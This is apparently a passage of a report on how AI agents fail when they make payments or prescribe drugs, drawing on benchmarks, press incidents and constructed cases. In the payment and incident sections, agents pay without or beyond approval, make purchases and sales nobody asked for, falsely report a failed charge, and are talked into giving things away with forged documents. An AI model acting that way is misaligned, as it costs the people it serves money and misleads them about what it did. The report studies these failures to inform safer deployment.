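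These scores probably understate how agents would do in an ordinary office. Benchek and colleagues chose material on which three earlier models had scored poorly, and they left out tasks in which an accountant would ask a colleague for help. Newer models have also come out since the test in July. The kinds of failure are still informative. Most of the 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models failed in reasoning, and none failed mainly because of a mistake in using a tool. The models usually found the right documents and often worked out the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong rule or the wrong authorisation. For example, Claude Fable 5 took a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. The agent in the constructed case fails in a similar way, because it has the bank charge available but doesn't use it.

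*FinBalance* (2026) found that a model can write entries with the right accounts and amounts and still add them up into a wrong balance sheet. In a test run by the accounting software vendor DualEntry, the best model missed about one task in six (*Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, 2026).

A firm choosing a reconciliation tool may lose less money with an ordinary program than with an agent. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a full year of tax records for invented Brazilian companies and planted errors in them. Each missed error cost the expected fine, and each false alarm cost R$250 of an accountant's time. On clean documents, the strongest set of fixed rules lost an average of R$108 per company, while the best agent lost R$5,699. The gap was smaller on badly scanned documents, where the rules lost R$4,937 and the agent lost R$5,986.

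The fixed rules had weaknesses too. In a later round, they missed all 15 errors that depended on a delivery date with the month written as a word, and an agent found all 15. Adding an agent's findings to those of the rules produced nine more real errors, but also 123 more false alarms. Theodoro and Theodoro treat all these results as exploratory, and their agents could only flag errors, not pay anyone. When an agent like that wrongly reports an invoice as unpaid, an accountant loses a few minutes. In the constructed case, where the agent could pay, the same false alarm cost €48,200 before the retry doubled it.

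### Tests on payments

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all. One task closely resembles the constructed case. The agent had to credit a customer for two returns and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, agents credited amounts that already had the fees deducted and then charged the fees again. In 23 of those 27, the customer ended up $344.20 short. All four models made this mistake, in which each of the two actions looked correct on its own.

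Agents also paid without permission. Nine tasks required approval for a particular action and amount. Agents took the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval terms in 41, acting before approval in 31 and paying a different amount in ten. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon had approval for only $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after reading that a request was still pending. Grok 4.7 followed the approval terms in all 67 of its attempts, but it could still act on a guess. In one run, it noted that the customer had not said how much money to keep for wages, moved $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account anyway, and offered to change the split later.

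A reconciliation that compares only totals can miss such errors. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. The agents paid out exactly $40,000 in all 32 attempts, but in 15 of them the partners received the wrong amounts.

The strongest models did better in *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which tested 12 models with real but tiny payments in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Each model carried out 80 payment tasks, buying financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. In 55 of the failures, the main fault was a duplicate payment, and in another 55 it was paying more than the listed price. Three models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) failed only one task each, and none of them paid a wrong amount or overspent its budget.

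The models differed most when a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Agents paid again in 52 of 108 such cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. These agents could look up their own purchases before paying. In the constructed case, the agent's statement was an hour old, so checking it would not have helped. Each model attempted each task only once. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the agents used.

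These tests give mixed results on whether agents can handle money. Gemini 4 Argon made no payment errors when it bought data, but it broke the approval terms in 17 of 64 attempts at Rupawalla's simulated banks. A firm therefore learns little from a model's score on someone else's payments, and would need to test the agent on the firm's own records and approval rules.

### How small error rates compound

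Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The chance that it completes *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A firm that processes 1,000 transactions a month with an agent that is right 99.9% of the time can expect a month without errors only about one time in three. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), makes the same point with 10,000 records, where 99.9% accuracy still leaves ten records wrong.

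The formula overstates the risk when something catches the mistakes. If a check finds nine in ten errors before they do harm, an error rate of 1% effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without a harmful mistake rises from 37% to 90%. Many bookkeeping errors are found this way, because the books don't balance or a supplier complains. But a payment needs to be checked before release, because once the money has been sent, the company can only try to get it back.

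It can also be too optimistic, because one mistake can cause others. In AccountingBench, for example, wrong entries in the books led the models to make more, so the error rate rose over the year. In the constructed case, one false belief, that the invoice is unpaid, leads to the second and third payments and the false explanation of the first.

Errors also cluster in particular tasks. In Rupawalla's results, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 55% of its attempts at the 25 tasks that needed no conversation with the user. It passed all eight attempts on 32% of those tasks and failed all eight on another 20%. If every attempt had independently had a 55% chance of success, it would have passed all eight on about 0.8% of tasks. These results don't fit the description in ICAEW's article, which calls the errors of language models "essentially random".

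An agent may handle one kind of transaction perfectly for months and get another kind wrong every time. If it misreads one deducted bank fee, it will probably misread the next one too. An accuracy of 99.9% means an average of about ten errors in 10,000 records, but all ten may concern the same supplier. A manager who spot-checks twenty domestic payments could find them all correct while the agent sends every foreign payment with a fee twice.

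The same caution applies to the €96,400 loss. Multiplying the small chance of a mistaken payment by the small chance of a lost reply may correctly show that two extra payments are very unlikely for a single invoice on an ordinary day. But when a bank's system is overloaded, replies can go missing for hours, and an agent working through a long list of exceptions may then send many of its payments twice.

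## Recorded cases of agents spending or moving money

Outside tests, there are few documented cases of agents spending or moving money against someone's wishes, and most of the sums are small. The most alarming report concerns some of the largest US banks, but it describes no loss.

### Agents inside American bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, published by the news site Axios on October 22, that major American banks had detected outside AI agents working inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their usernames and passwords. The agents had permission, because the passwords worked and the customers wanted the agents there, but they lacked authority under most banks' rules, which require customers to log in themselves.

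Mills also reported that some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres or "appear to take actions independent of user instructions". This claim is more serious, but the evidence for it is thin because Mills relied on unnamed sources and identified no specific transaction or amount lost. Mills named four banks that were trying to contain the risk, but did not say which of them had found agents in accounts. Reuters said it could not immediately verify Mills's report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

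One of the four, Morgan Stanley, told Mills that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". What this rules out depends on the meaning of "rogue". Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, uses the word for agents that try to log in on a client's behalf, even if the client asked them to. In a narrower sense, an agent is rogue only if it defies its user or gets into an account uninvited. If Morgan Stanley meant the narrower sense, its statement could be true even if it had seen many agents that its customers had invited. Mills's sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents.

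Mills later gave a calmer description in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), saying that many cases would just be customers giving a password to an agent the bank had not vetted. The report is therefore good evidence that customers share bank passwords with agents, which the banks' public restrictions also support, but weak evidence that agents have moved customers' money against their wishes.

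The only public figures on scale come from Schwab. Wurster said the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). That is very few, given that more than 10 million people had set up Muse alone, but the figures include only attempts that Schwab recognised.

### Why a bank cannot tell whose idea a payment was

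In each of three hypothetical cases, a bank receives a valid login and an order to send $900. In the first, a customer asks an agent how much they owe a builder, and the agent commits a boundary violation by paying the builder $900. In the second, a customer tells an agent to pay the builder $900, and it does. In the third, the customer has never used an agent, but a thief's agent logs in with their password and sends $900 to an account in the builder's name.

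The first two differ in the conversation between the customer and the agent, which the bank never sees. The bank may not know that software is using the account, because an agent with a password can use the same web pages as the customer. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to distinguish one agent from another, or an agent the user had authorised from one that had gone rogue and got into the account.

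Banks look for payments that don't fit a customer's habits. This may catch a thief, but it could miss an agent paying a regular supplier twice, because payments to that supplier are normal for the customer.

*'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reported that Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, through which an agent would identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. This could help a bank tell an agent the customer invited from one used by a thief. It would distinguish between the first two customers only if the permission covered a particular payment, because a general permission to "help with my bills" would fit both.

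### What the banks have restricted

JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents it detects using a customer's banking credentials, a spokesperson told Hong. It still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect bank accounts to other companies' apps. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it also blocks some credential-sharing services that agents can use to move money, according to EconoTimes. Bank of America bars agents from moving money, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026). Cohen, citing the Financial Times, reported similar limits at Citigroup.

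Schwab blocks agents that log in with a client's password, but it lets some AI models connect through a channel it controls, where they can look up balances and research but cannot move money. Some clients already trade through AI models. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial in which traders can connect one model, with more to follow. Mills found that most banks had authorised read-only access for agents or were moving towards it.

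The bankers mainly argue that they would be letting in software they cannot control. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called it "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Wurster added that clients can't control these agents either, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when one makes a mistake. Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a group of global banks had already warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

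Customers can reply that it is their money and that they should choose who helps them manage it. Banks already let budgeting apps such as Quicken read account data, and several bank executives admitted to Mills that customers will want to use agents. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* expressed hope that banks would not ban agents entirely. Wurster doubts that many clients want to give agents their credentials, because few logins have been blocked. But some clients may not try because they expect Schwab to block the agent, and other clients' agents may log in without being detected.

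The banks also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. Cohen reported that Schwab's shares fell more than 6% in a single session on fear of Muse, and Schwab has since introduced its own AI assistant, Charley. The security argument may still be right, but these commercial motives are a reason to ask for evidence of actual losses. Businesses outside finance have set limits too. According to 金融界, Delta no longer lets customers book flights through agents, and Yelp admits only agents from providers that pay for access. Yelp's rule looks more like a business decision than a safety measure.

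Other firms have been more permissive. In May, the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each transaction. Germany's Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but users had to approve every trade and the assistants could not make payments or withdrawals. If Robinhood and Schwab both published how often agents made unwanted transactions, comparing the figures would help settle the dispute more than the arguments so far have.

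### Purchases and a sale that went wrong

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator had access to his grocery delivery account and bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. In this case and the others with a named victim, the agent did not log in to a bank.

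Fowler had asked Operator for a search, so the purchase went beyond his instruction. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, and that safeguard failed. The evidence is good because Fowler described his own instruction and the exact charge, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure. OpenAI has since replaced Operator.

In *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, Brown described trying Muse shortly after its launch in September 2026. The task was to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California, according to *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Le Fil IA's French summary of the article. Brown supplied payment details, and Muse displayed an error message saying that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through.

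When Brown showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a confirmation number. Muse had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved Brown a second bill of $408 before taxes and fees.

This resembles the constructed case of the supplier's invoice, in which an agent wrongly concluded that a payment had failed and sent it again, although it is unclear whether Muse made the second booking for that reason. Meta's separate approval for each purchase is much less useful when Muse wrongly tells the customer that the previous attempt failed. Brown's account is first-hand, but the details are less certain because Le Fil IA's AI agents write and publish its summaries without a human reading them first, and the summary's figure of $408 differs slightly from the $414 in Brown's headline.

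Muse also agreed to a sale without the seller's knowledge. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, was using it to handle a keyboard listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" although Robb was away. The buyer left after 20 minutes.

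Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) reports that Robb lost no money on the keyboard, but he said Muse had also accepted low offers without his approval. An agent that can agree to a price can therefore cost its owner money even if it cannot send payments.

The evidence about what happened is strong, because the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and spoke to both the buyer and the seller. It is less clear what Robb had authorised. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) explains that he had entered his address as the pickup location and that a standing message setting let Muse reply to buyers. He expected Muse to ask him again before anyone visited, and apparently did not realise how much its replies could commit him to. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*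 (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that Muse might have been acting on authorisation it already had.

There are no known, well-documented cases of Dots, OpenAI's rival to Muse, making an unwanted payment, but the product is so new that this is little reassurance.

### Agents with money of their own

A developer who worked at OpenAI created an agent called Lobstar Wilde and gave it its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. In February 2026, a stranger on X asked the agent for a small donation towards an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent the stranger its entire holding of a token named after it, which press reports valued at roughly $250,000 or more. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers at the quoted price.

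The developer said the agent had restarted after a technical fault and lost track of how much it held. The wallet evidently had no limit to stop the agent from transferring everything in it, and nobody could reverse the transfer.

The transfer is unusually well documented because the token trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see when the tokens moved and where they went. The blockchain doesn't record why they moved, so outsiders depend on the developer for the explanation. Some caution about that explanation is reasonable, because the story also brought the token a great deal of attention, which can raise its price.

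Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the AI testing company Andon Labs, is much better documented. For about a month in 2025, a Claude model ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Its job was to make a profit. The business started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 by the end.

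Most of the loss came from the agent's poor decisions. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to staff who talked it into them. Setting prices was its job, so these were errors rather than boundary violations. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

Project Vend falls between a controlled test and a real incident. The money and products were real, but many customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed seeing what they could get the agent to do. Anthropic also chose what to publish, although the results reflected poorly on its product.

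In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting a customer a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But the agents running it were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until an employee pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. The contract fit the agents' purpose and might have been profitable, but they had no authority to make it.

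Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested a similar shop in their office in late 2025, and it did worse. They persuaded the agent to give away its stock and order a PlayStation, partly by showing it forged board documents. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The journalists were trying to make it fail, so the result shows that people could manipulate the agent but doesn't show how it would have done with ordinary customers.

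### What incident reports leave out

Many other stories about agents emptying accounts or running up huge bills give a large sum but no named company, person, date or document. Some may be true, but nobody can check them, so they should not count as evidence. Repetition doesn't make a story more reliable either. EconoTimes and CBS News both covered the agents in bank accounts, but both relied on Mills's reporting, so all three articles rest on the same unnamed sources.

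Reports also tend to become exaggerated as others repeat them. Mills wrote that some agents "appear" to act independently of instructions, while a TechRadar headline described agents as "going rogue inside bank accounts", with no such qualification. American Banker's headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* greatly overstates the findings of the survey it reports. The information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 34% chose shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline adds the two figures, but a bank can have a shutdown procedure and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations.

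An agent's own explanation is not reliable evidence either. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent" about the keyboard sale, and several accounts treated this as a confession. But a language model produces such a statement the same way as any other text, and it may just be agreeing with an accusation. In the hotel case, Muse falsely stated that the card had not been charged. A log of the agent's actions, a bank statement or a message kept by the other party is much better evidence.

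In all the individual cases, the agent used access that somebody had given it. The bank restrictions would not have prevented any of them, because no agent had to log in to a bank. The size of the loss depended less on how bad the mistake was than on how much the agent had access to and whether anyone could undo the transaction. Buying eggs when asked only to look for them is a clear violation, but it cost $31.43. Muse's double booking cost Brown nothing extra because a hotel employee agreed to cancel a room. Lobstar Wilde's mistake was expensive because the agent controlled the whole wallet and nobody could take the tokens back.

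Journalists, a technology reviewer and an AI company appear so often in these cases because they have an audience and a reason to publish. Ordinary customers usually complain to the shop or the card company instead. If each of Muse's 10 million users made one purchase and one in 10,000 went wrong, there would be 1,000 bad purchases, and nearly all would end in a refund or an argument with customer service. A handful of published cases is compatible with that error rate, but also with a much higher or lower one.

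Some losses never become complaints because nobody notices that an agent paid slightly too much or bought something slightly worse than the customer wanted. The largest gap in the recorded cases concerns businesses. None of the cases comes from a company's accounts department, although the sums there are larger and a duplicate payment can look routine. A firm whose reconciliation bot paid a supplier twice would probably ask for the money back and tell nobody else.

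## How a prescribing assistant comes to issue an unsafe prescription

A prescription is unsafe if its expected harm to the patient exceeds its expected benefit, given what a careful prescriber would have found out. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a prescription was safe, because a patient may have an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted, or take a dangerous combination for years and stay well. Judging a prescription also requires knowing about the patient, since tablets that are safe for one person can harm another.

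The examples in this table are constructed.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong drug | A patient takes hydralazine for blood pressure. The assistant orders hydroxyzine, an antihistamine with a similar name. |
| Wrong dose or frequency | The assistant orders a weekly tablet as a daily one. |
| Interaction | The assistant renews simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for a patient who is taking the antibiotic clarithromycin. Together they can cause severe muscle damage. |
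| Contraindication (a condition that rules a drug out) | The assistant renews propranolol for a patient who has developed asthma. The drug can narrow the airways. |
| Missed monitoring | The assistant renews lithium, although nobody has measured the level in the patient's blood for over a year. |
| Harmful failure to prescribe | The assistant closes a request for a blood thinner because a form is incomplete. The patient runs out and has a stroke. |

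### A renewal within the rules

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman with reduced kidney function takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. A prescribing assistant is allowed to renew it at the same dose for up to 90 days. Six weeks ago, a heart clinic with a separate record system started her on spironolactone, a drug that helps the body shed fluid. The clinic wrote to her family doctor asking for a blood test, but nobody at the practice has read the letter.

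The assistant's interaction checker compares lisinopril with the other medicines on her record and finds no problem, because spironolactone isn't listed there. The assistant asks whether she has started any new medicines. She says no, because after six weeks she thinks of spironolactone as her usual water tablet. She also reports no symptoms. The assistant sends a 90-day renewal to her pharmacy.

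Taking lisinopril and spironolactone together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The kidneys remove potassium from the blood, partly in response to a hormone called aldosterone. Lisinopril reduces the amount of aldosterone in the body and spironolactone blocks its effect, so the kidneys remove less potassium when a patient takes both. Her kidneys were already removing less than they should. High potassium often causes no symptoms until it disturbs the heartbeat, which can be fatal.

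Doctors prescribe these two drugs together, especially for heart failure, but they test the patient's potassium and kidney function soon after starting spironolactone and keep testing. This renewal is unsafe because it allows 90 days without a test. A careful prescriber could have avoided the harm even without knowing about the spironolactone, because the patient's last blood test was 11 months ago. For a woman of her age with weak kidneys, that is reason enough to order another test and supply only a few weeks of tablets in the meantime. Refusing the renewal outright would also have been risky, because her blood pressure could have risen.

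The assistant stayed inside its purpose, its permission and its authority. The drug, the dose and the length of the supply were all allowed.

### Seven times the dose

In a second constructed case, a man with rheumatoid arthritis takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, as six 2.5 mg tablets. He moves to a new clinic, where a clerk copies his medicines from a hospital letter into the record. The form sets the frequency to "daily" by default, and the clerk doesn't notice. The record now shows 15 mg a day, or 105 mg a week, seven times the intended amount.

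When he asks for more tablets, the assistant finds the same drug and 15 mg dose on his record and renews it as a daily dose for 30 days. The order is for 180 tablets, when four weekly doses would need 24. A pharmacist may well question the order, but if not, the label will list the dose as six tablets every day. A man who has taken methotrexate every Monday for years would probably notice the mistake, but one who started last month might not, and neither might a relative who fills his pill box from the label.

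Methotrexate interferes with cell division. When it is taken weekly at low doses, the days between doses give the bone marrow and gut lining time to recover. Daily doses can cause mouth ulcers and then a collapse in blood cell production, which leaves the patient open to infection. Patients have died after taking a weekly dose daily by mistake.

Here the assistant did exceed its authority, because no clinician had ever prescribed a daily dose. A rule requiring the renewal to match the record would not have stopped it, because the record was wrong. The hospital letter, the previous pharmacy's dispensing history or a software limit on the weekly dose would have exposed the mistake.

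### Severe errors are mostly omissions

The central failure in the lisinopril case was a missing test, and missing steps were also the main problem found in the best-known study of harm from medical AI, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 real consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, plus ten variants of each, with changes to details that should not affect the answer. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors who rated the action agreed.

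The current version covers 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of even the worst system.

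These figures are not error rates for renewals, because the consultations covered every kind of decision, not only medicines, and were difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist. The automatic grader was also strict, and often counted a step as omitted if the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The pattern is still relevant, because a renewal assistant that overlooks the need for a test will renew the prescription without one, and nothing on the prescription will show that the test is missing.

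Older models gave openly dangerous advice more often. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, four models from the GPT-4 generation proposed regimens for eight intensive care cases, and between 16.3% and 57.1% of those regimens included something life-threatening. These patients were much sicker than those in the other study, so comparing the two studies can't show how much models have improved.

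### What the record and the patient leave out

A medical record can omit drugs that a patient takes, and it can also list drugs that the patient never took. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read medical charts, points out that an order for a medicine doesn't prove that the patient received it. Outdated records are also a problem, as they are with payments. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for hospital managers, warns that a patient's condition may have changed since the agent last updated its information.

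Unlike careful prescribers, language models often don't ask more questions when they encounter such gaps. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the real records of 277 patients of Britain's National Health Service. The system had to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose a solution, and an experienced clinician then checked its answers.

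The clinician found problems that needed action in 206 patients, and the system had flagged all of them. It was much worse at working out what was wrong and what to do about it. Its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), and 59 of those 130 needed no change.

Few of the mistakes came from a lack of medical knowledge. Of 178 failures, 25 were factual errors, such as a false belief about what a branded tablet contained. In the other 153, the system failed to take account of the patient's situation or of how care works in practice. In 42 patients it acted too early, for example by relying on old information without checking that it was still true. It also recommended restarting several heart drugs for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months before, even though her care should probably have focused on comfort.

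The system had only coded entries, without doctors' notes, and could not ask anyone questions. A prescribing assistant can question the patient, but the answers may be incomplete. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in a test of health agents that talk to simulated patients. The agent sees the patient's record but has to find out through conversation why the patient has come. Some patients play down their symptoms, and others are vague and forget details.

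Copying makes a wrong entry look more reliable. In the methotrexate case, the clerk's mistake passes from the clinic's record to the assistant's order, then to the pharmacy's system and the label on the box. Anyone who compares those four sources will find they agree. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes the same problem in chains of agents, where each agent treats the previous agent's output as authoritative.

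### Agreeing with the patient and adjusting the dose

Patients sometimes ask for drugs that they shouldn't have. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 language models resisted such requests in 1,425 simulated emergency consultations. Another model played a patient who pressed across ten exchanges for something that medical guidelines advise against. The models playing the doctor had the guidelines in their instructions, but they still agreed to antibiotics in 37.9% of consultations about a probable viral sinus infection and to opioids in 27.2% of those about recent back pain.

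Of the 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, two never gave in to the simulated patient, which shows that refusal is achievable, and at least one gave in every time. It made little difference whether the patient used fear, persistence or supposed research papers. Neither newer models nor those with better scores on medical exams were consistently more resistant, so a clinic can't infer from a model's exam results that it will refuse a patient.

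Most people who ask for a renewal already have a legitimate prescription, so they rarely need to argue. The less obvious risk is that the patient expects approval and also supplies every answer that might lead the assistant to refuse.

An assistant can also drift from renewing a dose to adjusting it. Suppose a man mentions that he has been taking two blood pressure tablets a day instead of one. If the assistant updates the order to match, it has doubled the prescribed dose, although the change may look like a correction to the record. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls this scope creep, in which an agent takes on a neighbouring task because its instructions were ambiguous.

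Normand and colleagues found a real example of a similar confusion. A 56-year-old woman was taking ramipril, a drug related to lisinopril, as one 2.5 mg tablet and one 1.25 mg tablet. The system flagged the smaller tablet as a duplicate and recommended stopping it. Her doctor had intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides, so the change would have cut her dose by a third. An assistant that removed apparent duplicates before renewing prescriptions would make the same change without anyone deciding to lower the dose.

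### Knowing when to escalate

All these problems would matter less if the assistant reliably passed doubtful cases to a clinician. In Vatanparvar and colleagues' test, models differed most in this. Ten models each handled the same 1,200 scenarios, with tools that included one for refills and one for new prescriptions. A panel of AI graders judged the conversations, and the researchers compared the panel's scores with those of clinicians. On triage (judging how urgent a problem is and what care it needs), pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest.

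Agents often acted on administrative requests without asking any clinical questions. An agent can easily mistake a renewal for an administrative request, because the patient wants more of the same tablets and the agent has a tool that supplies them. The strongest models failed on clinical safety in only 1% to 3% of cases, even though the researchers had made two thirds of the scenarios complicated.

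An assistant that escalated every request would miss no dangerous orders, but it would be useless. *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* reports how 40 models handled this trade-off in April 2026 on 492 hospital scenarios written by drug safety experts. The models flagged between 81.4% and 100% of the dangerous orders, but passed only 6.1% to 81.8% of the safe ones. Three models caught every dangerous order, but they also flagged more than three quarters of the safe ones.

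Suppose that 50 of 1,000 renewal requests are unsafe, and that an assistant flags 96% of those and correctly passes 80% of the rest. It would escalate 48 unsafe requests and 190 safe ones, and renew two unsafe ones. A clinician would find a real problem in about one in five escalated cases, and people who see many false alarms tend to stop reading alerts carefully.

### Agents inside health records

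Agents that place orders in a record system can fail in ways that agents that only write recommendations can't. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a working copy of a record system, on 100 tasks based on real specialist consultations. Tasks took an average of 27 steps, such as looking up a test result or ordering a drug. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, but only 28% on all three attempts. Newer models have come out since.

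About half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely and found that both models seldom reached a wrong conclusion. More often, their reasoning was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, which fits the omissions that Wu and colleagues found. Sometimes an agent wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it, and a doctor who read the note would assume that the patient was getting the drug.

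Agents do much better on simpler tasks. In MedAgentBench, an older test, an agent mostly has to retrieve one result or place one order. The best models now complete about 94% of its tasks, according to *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a specialised healthcare model.

That figure could hide the mistake in the lisinopril case. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs on MedAgentBench and planted one error in each copy. In 38 copies, Ghafouri deleted the laboratory check that should come before an order and left the order in place. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38. Because Ghafouri planted these errors, the study doesn't show how often agents make them, but it shows that a test can pass an agent that skipped the laboratory check.

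Ghafouri also asked six AI models to judge the runs. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell a faulty run from a correct one that gave the same answer, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They did far better when they could also see each action and the data the record system returned. Together with a checker that applied fixed rules to the full record, they caught 97% of the planted errors. The only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses was MedGemma, a version of one of Google's models trained for medicine.

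An agent may also treat the same patient differently from one day to the next. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times without changing anything. With a common randomness setting, the small model Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders varied between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, the content of the orders varied, such as the dose or the test ordered. When the researchers turned the randomness almost off, the content no longer varied, though some orders still went to the wrong part of the record system.

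A clinic would probably use a larger model, but size alone doesn't remove the problem. Normand and colleagues ran their much larger system ten times on each of 190 patients and got highly consistent results for only 27, so one good answer about a patient is weak evidence that the next will be as good.

### Comparison with human prescribers

Doctors make prescribing errors too, but estimates of how many depend on what counts as an error. Normand and colleagues drew most of their sample from a group of 200,000 patients, of whom 8,326 (about 4%) had at least one of ten warning signs of hazardous prescribing. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) cites a study at a children's hospital in which pharmacists found at least one error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. The first figure covers patients with one of a few serious risks, while the second covers prescriptions with any error a pharmacist could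 find. Estimates of harm are just as uncertain. Normand and colleagues cite a range of 1,700 to 22,000 deaths a year from medication errors in the United Kingdom, including deaths from mistakes made after the prescription was written.

Giving people and models the same cases is fairer. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist doctors each write treatment plans for six of the study's cases, with and without AI. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional references, but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. The grading probably favours models somewhat, since a busy doctor may not write down an obvious follow-up appointment.

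Pharmacists who check prescriptions also miss errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested pharmacists and a model on 91 prescribing errors. A pharmacist working with the model was the most accurate, at 61%. On errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone.

These comparisons support using a model to check a doctor's prescriptions more than they support letting it prescribe. Human prescribers had left problems in the treatment of 206 of Normand and colleagues' patients, a proportion far above normal because the researchers deliberately chose many high-risk patients. The system noticed something wrong in all 206 cases, but it identified every problem and proposed the right solution in only 71. A false alarm in a review takes some of a clinician's time, whereas an agent with permission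 to prescribe would have carried out the wrong solutions.

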